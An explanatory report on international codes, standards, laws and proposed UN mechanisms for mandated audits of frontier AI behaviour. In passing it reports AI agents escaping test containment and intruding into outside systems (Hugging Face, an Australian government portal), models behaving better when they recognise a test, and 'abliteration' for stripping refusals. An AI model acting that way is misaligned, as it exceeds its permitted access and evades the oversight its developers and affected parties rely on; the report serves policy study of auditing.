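# International standards and mandated audits of AI behaviour

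## What a behavioural audit is, and how a standard comes to bind

A behavioural audit is a structured test of what an AI system does, carried out by someone other than its developer. The auditor gives the system tasks, records how it responds, compares the responses with a criterion fixed beforehand and reports the result to someone outside the company. Heads of government and researchers have proposed rules, applying in more than one country, that would make such audits compulsory for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of the argument over these proposals is about who does the testing, how much they may see, and what happens to a developer whose model fails.

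A test must meet four conditions to be an audit. First, the tester must be independent. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, treats even an outside consultant as part of the company if the company controls them. Second, the criterion must be set before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect. Third, the auditor must have access to the system. Fourth, the audit must end in a report on which something depends, such as permission to release the model, a contract or a fine.

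Without these conditions, an audit is just an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with nearly fifty contributors, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. A developer that runs its new model through a set of hacking puzzles the week before launch has evaluated it, and an auditor may use the same puzzles in an audit.

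A behavioural audit also differs from two other kinds of examination. In an audit of management procedures, the auditor reads release checklists and interviews staff to learn whether people follow the company's own rules for making decisions. A company with excellent paperwork could pass even if its model is dangerous. In an inspection of data centres, the inspector examines the computing hardware and its use. The inspector might find a large undeclared training run, but would learn little about how the resulting model behaves.

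Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at all three, because a behavioural audit can describe the tested model accurately and still give a misleading picture of the company. Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and the tested version may be the best behaved. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that someone must also examine the process that produced the model, because tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model.

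Auditors use "verification" to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, for instance that a developer used as much computing power as it reported. Diplomats use it to mean checking that another party to an agreement is keeping it. An audit can serve both purposes, but the second is much harder because the party under examination may be a rival state with reasons to cheat.

### How much the auditor may see

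*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its labels for levels of access from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can only send requests to the model and read its responses. For example, she can ask it to break into a practice server and see whether it succeeds. If it fails, she may not know whether it was unable or unwilling, so some developers also give auditors access to a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse.

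Grey-box access gives an auditor some of the model's internal information. The auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next fragment of text, and so learn, without collecting thousands of answers, that a dangerous answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing.

With white-box access, an auditor can examine all of the model's parameters (its weights) and its internal activity as it runs, and can retrain it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Suppose a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, and a classifier applied to the model's internal activity cannot detect which. That result is stronger evidence than many sample conversations that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

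A further category, "outside-the-box" access, covers everything around the model, including training data, documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor who can read the internal reports could discover that the company published only the scores it obtained with its safeguards switched on.

Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues reserve retraining for white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts one form of it as grey-box. A rule that granted auditors "grey-box access" without defining it would invite disputes over what it allowed, so drafters would do better to list each permission.

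Charnock and colleagues treat time as a part of access, alongside the model and the information about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find the obvious problems but cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

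*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues consider this too little for a rigorous audit, because a finite number of questions can show that a fault exists but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access for an audit need not be enough for a rigorous one. Deeper access carries risks, however. An auditor who sees output probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's design, and a leak of the weights would be far worse. Developers can reduce these risks by running the auditor's tests on their own servers or by having auditors work on site.

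### From specification to legal consequence

A standard is a written specification of what must be done or measured. It binds nobody by itself, but becomes binding in steps. For example, suppose a developer is about to release Kestrel, a model that writes code and operates a computer, and several governments want assurance that it will not access machines without permission.

Someone has to write the requirement down, and ordinary words are often too imprecise. Kestrel might break into a computer because a criminal asked it to, or unasked, as a shortcut in some other job. Brundage and colleagues classify these separately, as intentional misuse and unintended behaviour. The two need separate tests, one of what the model can do and another of what it tends to do. The drafters also have to settle whether a failed attempt counts, and whether the requirement covers the bare model or the product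 with its tools and filters. If they write only that developers should take intrusion seriously, nobody can audit against the text. ANSI (2010), the American standards institute, pointed out that ISO 26000, the international guidance on social responsibility, likewise contains no requirements that anyone could use to audit or certify an organisation.

Precisely drafted standards can become outdated. Manheim and colleagues doubt that standards written today will still suffice in a year. They recall that people once assumed a model that only produces text could not carry out a project in several stages. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT made language models do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. They propose a standing board that keeps revising the audit methods.

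The auditor next chooses a test method. She might build a practice network, put valuable files on a machine that Kestrel has no permission to use, and give Kestrel a task that would be easier with those files. She must also decide how many runs to make. If Kestrel stays within bounds in 300 independent runs, its true rate of intrusion could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). At that rate, a system that handles a million such tasks a day would break in ten thousand times a day. Even this bound holds only for tasks like the ones in the test. The method can also fail if a developer who knows the test cases corrects the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, or if the model recognises the exercise as a test and behaves better than usual.

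Someone must then check that the auditor is competent. Certification is an independent body's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard's requirements, and accreditation is a further body's confirmation that the certifier is competent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates. Separate certification bodies do that, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISO does not require this check, so each certification body decides whether to seek accreditation. Unless a law requires accreditation, Kestrel's developer could pick a certifier that nobody has examined. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. They also cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of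 their revenue from a few large clients.

Suppose Kestrel passes. A useful certificate identifies the version and settings under test, the period of validity and the degree of confidence that a sceptic may place in the result. For that last item Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels:

- The lowest takes from a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements.
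- The next takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor gathers most of the evidence directly and confirms that the audited model is the one in use.
- The third involves white-box access over several years and can catch most concealment.
- The highest is meant to hold up even against a company, or a state, that sets out to deceive.

According to the January 2026 assessment, the two upper levels were not yet feasible. The sample finding for the lowest level, which would suit Kestrel well, is that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks of testing from outside that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit would catch a model that writes working attack code under standard tests, but it would miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out and any system the company had not disclosed.

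The certificate can also become outdated as soon as the developer connects Kestrel to a new tool or loosens a filter, because either change may alter Kestrel's behaviour even though the weights stay the same. Under the proposal, findings would therefore lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

Governments take the last step in making a standard binding. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* argues that standards can define how to control an AI agent and what evidence it must leave behind, but only governments can decide who has to comply, who inspects and what the penalties are. A legislature could, for example, forbid Kestrel's release without a certificate. An audit is mandated when the law requires it and sets a consequence for refusing or failing it.

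This step fails if the law requires the audit but attaches no consequence to a bad result, or if another country does not accept the certificate. (Under mutual recognition, states agree to accept each other's certificates as their own.) The step comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights, since nobody can recall them. A rule that applies only at release does not address harm during development. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

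### Whom each instrument binds

The same sentence about intrusion could stand in four kinds of document, with very different results for Kestrel's developer.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Nobody in law; companies or states adopt it voluntarily | Usually no penalty beyond criticism and loss of reputation |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, contract or treaty refers to it | Refusal or loss of a certificate |
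| National law | Developers within the state's jurisdiction, which may include foreign firms that sell there | Fines, orders or a ban on release, depending on the law |
| Treaty | The states that join it; companies usually only through the national laws those states pass | Whatever the treaty provides, from a dispute procedure to sanctions; sometimes only diplomatic pressure |

In practice governments combine them. A treaty could oblige its members to pass laws, those laws could require a certificate, and the certificate could rest on a technical standard. But one does not automatically lead to another, and Manheim and colleagues note that standards for auditing do not necessarily imply regulation.

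Demand for an international mandate rose in 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems got into outside computers during testing. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for compulsory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. According to Biometric Update, twenty-two leaders signed it, but the United States and China did not.

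There are four competing positions on what should come next. Some people want a UN agency that sets standards and verifies compliance. Others want a coalition of states to make audits a condition of access to their markets. A third group would rely on independent auditors under national law, and a fourth opposes any international mandate. Their disagreement rests on three questions: whether behavioural audits detect what they are meant to detect, whether states can check one another's compliance without exposing secrets, and whether the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, would accept such audits.

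## Codes, standards and laws in force at the end of 2026

Under most government codes and laws for frontier AI, developers test their own models and decide how much outsiders may see. The European Union has moved furthest from this arrangement. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose model, test it, and fine a provider that refuses. The commitments with the widest international membership are voluntary.

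### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the G7 group of large industrial democracies issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It lists eleven actions. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external tests, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Others include reporting publicly what a system can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents. The code does not specify a test, a tester or a pass mark, so the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary coding model, could claim to have followed it after hiring a consultant to attack the model for an afternoon.

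The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese firms Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank.

The reports are mostly prose in which companies describe how they classify risks, whether they bring in outside experts, how they handle incidents and how they label AI-generated content. A reader can learn that a company red-teams its models, but not necessarily how many of the attacks succeeded. Companies are hard to compare because each describes its methods in its own terms. The OECD does not test the models itself, and a company that reports nothing faces no penalty.

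Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers and Chinese ones such as Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

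This rule is strict on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds. The wording on outside testing is also loose. Companies are to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They are also to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies during 2025, all of them among the twenty Seoul signatories. By that count, eight signatories had no published policy. One of the twelve, xAI, had only a draft ready by the summit.

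It is harder to judge whether companies have kept their promises about particular models. Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short document on its safety tests about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could point to a clause that settled the dispute.

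Governments have begun to build the testing capacity that these codes depend on. In November 2024 a group of government AI institutes held the first meeting of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare methods and run joint tests. The network issues no certificates and has no power to demand a model from a developer or stop a release. In late 2025 the members dropped the phrase "AI safety institutes" from the network's name, after the British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their own names.

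### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty heads of government, executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The latest official list of signatories accompanies the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later. The nine governments on the list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China are not on the list.

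The Dutch ministry's list of signatories may not be reliable. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated on the evening of the meeting, lists only six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The three other governments may have signed later, since the Call remains open. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to the French communiqué reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The ministry may therefore have listed participants as signatories. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the event as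 a call that the prime minister joined.

The texts also differ on verification. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the host, include it among the areas where signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. Even in the fuller version, the word appears only once, and no clause sets out who would verify what.

The Call contains three commitments. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers pledge to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. It would cover both of Kestrel's possible faults, breaking into a computer for a criminal and breaking into one unasked. But the framework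 has yet to be written, and the signatories set no deadline and assigned nobody to draft it. They hope the International Network will help make methods and results comparable.

The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could improve on the OECD's prose answers, because outsiders could compare the results for two models directly. Much depends on who decides which findings are sensitive, which the Call does not specify. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack should stay private, but a developer might also want to withhold the rate at which such attacks succeeded, which is the figure outsiders most need.

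The second commitment, on responsibility, includes the strongest sentence in the Call. In it, the signatories undertake to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The standards are those that the competent national authorities have established or recognised, so a developer has none to comply with if the authorities have not established or recognised any.

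In a separate passage, frontier developers commit unconditionally to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Suppose Kestrel's developer had signed. If it judged the risk to be low, it could conclude that an outside evaluation would be disproportionate. If it normally gave evaluators a week of black-box access, it could do the same again, since that is its existing practice. If the evaluators found that Kestrel broke into other machines, the developer could still release it, because it promised only to support the evaluation, not to act on the result. The French communiqué, as ABC Color reported it, left these qualifiers out and described a commitment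 to make independent evaluation easier.

Developers make a firmer promise on shutdown, committing to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use. The promise would therefore cover cases like the July intrusion into Hugging Face. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The developers merely acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from those copies, for example by "abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. They add that any response should preserve the benefits of open weights.

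Policymakers committed to less in this part of the Call. They recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders. In the French communiqué, this became a commitment to clarify liability.

The third commitment covers sharing information and early warnings. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. The language on incident reports is weaker. Signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help". Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* compares the idea with the aviation industry's black boxes, which let investigators reconstruct what happened before a crash. Aviation investigators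 can compel an airline to hand over the box, but the Call gives nobody similar power over a developer's logs.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call lacks enforcement power. The text sets no common limit on risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both claim to have kept their word. Diario Huarpe points out that there are also no sanctions, no binding deadlines and no international authority that could order a suspension. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

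One could defend the Call by arguing that governments need a shared testing method before they can sensibly punish anyone for failing a test, and that the Call starts work on one. Governments and developers have also endorsed the same text. The French presidency called it the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is generous, given that twenty companies had made more specific promises under the Seoul commitments, including not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. The White House Accord, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary too.

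### Why an ISO certificate says little about behaviour

Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for AI management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records through which an organisation controls its AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that carry out certification audits, including the competence and impartiality of their auditors.

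An auditor assessing Kestrel's developer under ISO/IEC 42001 would check its risk assessment and its procedure for testing models, but would not need to give Kestrel any tasks. Under the standard, the organisation also sets its own objectives and decides which risks are acceptable. A developer that had decided to tolerate one break-in per hundred tasks could in principle pass, provided it had assessed the risk, recorded its reasons and followed its own procedure.

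Another problem is that certificates for management systems usually run for three years, with yearly check-up visits, and a developer may release many models in that time. The certificate stays valid because the company's procedures have not changed. The automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose would be unworkable for such a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 makes the certificate more trustworthy, since a competent auditor is less likely to accept a procedure that exists only on paper. It does not change what the auditor examines. A certificate may still help a behavioural auditor, because it is easier to work out which version of a model was tested, and by whom, when a company keeps good records.

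The European Union is developing standards with more legal force. These are harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why following the standard was not enough.

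In 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act from two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed the original deadline of April 2025. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. The committees wrote a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about an organisation's own objectives and risks, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people a product might harm. Also in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to make key standards available by the end of 2026. The EU has postponed the duties that these standards support until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

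Even if finished, these standards would not fully cover frontier models, because the Commission's request concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or scores people for credit. The request does not include a standard test of whether a general-purpose model breaks into computers or evades human control. The EU relies on a code of practice for those questions.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

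The AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

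The Act does not require an outsider to carry out the evaluation. CeSIA emphasises this in *Attachez vos ceintures*, an essay that compares AI with aviation and household goods. The group argues that a manufacturer cannot sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification. Developers of AI models assess themselves, against levels of acceptable risk that they also chose.

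This is an accurate account of the duty in the Act, but the Commission has had its own powers of enforcement since 2 August 2026. It can proceed in stages:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these do not settle whether the provider is complying, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
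3. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. Depending on what it finds, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

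For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a provider up to this amount for refusing access as well as for breaking the substantive rules. The AI Office evaluates a model when it has grounds to, but the Act does not require the Office to approve every release. The provision on access mentions source code but not weights, so a provider might dispute a request for the white-box access that Casper and colleagues consider necessary for a rigorous audit.

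The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a routine audit. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that have not signed, and they have to show compliance in some other way.

Under the Code, signatories ensure that qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. This is not required if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the full process, or if the signatory searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

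Both exceptions are reasonable. Few evaluators have the skills to test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and repeating every test for a trivial update would waste their time. But the provider is the first to judge whether either exception applies. For instance, a provider could describe Kestrel's successor as similarly safe when a small change in training had made it much more likely to take shortcuts. The AI Office can challenge that claim, though possibly only after the release.

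The provider sends the AI Office a report on the model, with the evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material from it. The deadline for a first report to the authorities on a serious incident is two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

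### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States but not China.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify it before it can take effect. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

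The convention would do little for behavioural audits even if many states ratified it. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The parties are to assess and reduce risks to these. They are also to require testing before first use and after significant changes "where appropriate", so each state decides when testing is needed. The rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state can apply the same rules or choose other measures that serve the convention's purpose. The convention does not cover matters of national security. The parties report to one another on what they have done, and no international body can fine a developer or inspect a model.

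### State laws in the United States

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers have come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks.

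The law defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of harm from a single incident, such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Copying a few files from a neighbouring server would fall far below this threshold, but if Kestrel could shut down a hospital network, its developer would have to address that risk in its framework.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part, though it need not use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required audits.

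California's SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must also send that office summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

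New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force at the end of 2026. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and issue annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have also considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

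Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors. The original text of SB 813 provides for private organisations designated by the attorney general to certify AI models. Certification is voluntary, but it gives a developer a defence in later lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 provides for auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would give Kestrel's developer fewer chances to hire an auditor nobody has examined, although enrolment alone does not prove that an auditor can test a frontier model.

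### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Testing | Who tests | What is published | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code and OECD reporting | Internal and independent external tests, with no set method | The developer and any outsiders it chooses | Answers to the OECD questionnaire | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment against the company's own thresholds | The developer; outsiders "as appropriate" | A safety framework | No penalty beyond criticism |
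| International Network | Joint tests by members; no duty on developers | State AI institutes | Methods and results that members choose to release | Nothing; it has no powers over developers |
| Paris Call | A common framework, still to be written | The developer; independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate" | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; non-sensitive findings | No penalty |
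| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | An audit of management procedures, not of a model's behaviour | A certification body | Usually the certificate alone | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act | State-of-the-art evaluation of models with systemic risk | The provider; the AI Office or its experts when the Commission investigates | No general duty to publish results | Restriction or recall of the model; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
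| EU Code of Practice | Internal and external evaluation, with two exceptions | The provider and independent evaluators | Summaries where necessary; the full report goes to the AI Office | Possible enforcement under the Act |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Testing "where appropriate", through national measures | Whoever national law designates | No set format for test results | Remedies under national law; no international fines |
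| California SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risks under the developer's own framework | The developer; it must disclose any role for outsiders | The framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Assessment under the developer's own safety protocol | The developer; a state office assesses developers | Safety protocols and the office's annual reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
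| California SB 813, original text | Voluntary certification | Private bodies designated by the attorney general | Depends on the certifying body's plan | Loss of the certificate and of the legal defence |

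## The case for a UN agency that sets standards and verifies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported. The developer was in California, and none of the codes and laws in force gives Australia a right to examine the model. With cases like this in mind, supporters of a UN agency argue that a risk that crosses borders needs a body where the affected countries have a seat, and that this body must be able to check what happens in the few countries where developers build frontier models.

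### What the supporters ask for

Stubb and Støre's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the main statement of this position. They call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can obtain scientific expertise and evaluations they trust. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

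The Call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but testing would become a legal duty only if governments legislated. The proposed institution could also enable verification without doing any itself, by publishing test methods and leaving the testing to national institutes. Støre went further, according to Anews, by comparing the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends its own inspectors. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the Call neither founds an agency nor defines a threshold, so governments would have to negotiate both.

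The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented twenty states and the European Commission. The states included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond Europe and its usual partners, but none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was among the signatories. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that 32 states and the Commission had signed by November. He also put the Paris Call at 17 states and ten developers, compared with the nine governments on the Dutch list.

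Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a related request on 7 September, two weeks before the launch. He urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to establish independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). He wanted common limits from the countries that host AI companies and from those in their supply chains. The supply-chain countries include those that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, and they could put pressure on developers by withholding supplies.

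In October about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to work on containment standards and incident reporting. Containment standards are rules for keeping an AI system inside its developer's test environment. A body with only these two tasks would be much easier to create than an inspectorate, because it could begin work without access to anyone's model weights.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch, but his own proposal is milder. At a summit in Barbados in November, he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that the framework would include coordinated approaches to testing, minimum transparency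 requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. Gill explained that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems, so it would not give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September the supporters had a chance to put their case directly to the United States and China, at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI that France called while it held the presidency. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

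The Council's responsibility is international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use to do harm. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* gave another reason, which was that algorithms interacting with one another might one day trigger a war.

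Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Council for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. He also wanted agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. These requests cover much of what the Call's signatories want an institution to do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council's members that none of them could contain the threat alone.

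The meeting ended without an agreement. The United States opposed any global regulator, while China spoke in favour of stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

### How the IAEA checks a state

The IAEA, founded in 1957, writes standards for nuclear safeguards, carries out inspections and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept them. A case can pass through six steps:

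1. The state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.
2. The state declares what it has. It hands over an opening inventory and the design of each facility, and afterwards reports every change.
3. Inspectors compare the declaration with the material. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind between visits. They are looking for a gap of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. With that much, the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.
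4. If the state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, inspectors can look for activities it has not declared. The state reports on more of its industry, such as uranium mines and centrifuge manufacture, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.
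5. The IAEA's Director General reports any problem to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 states. The Board decides, by a vote if necessary, whether the state has broken its agreement. No member has a veto.
6. The Board reports a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

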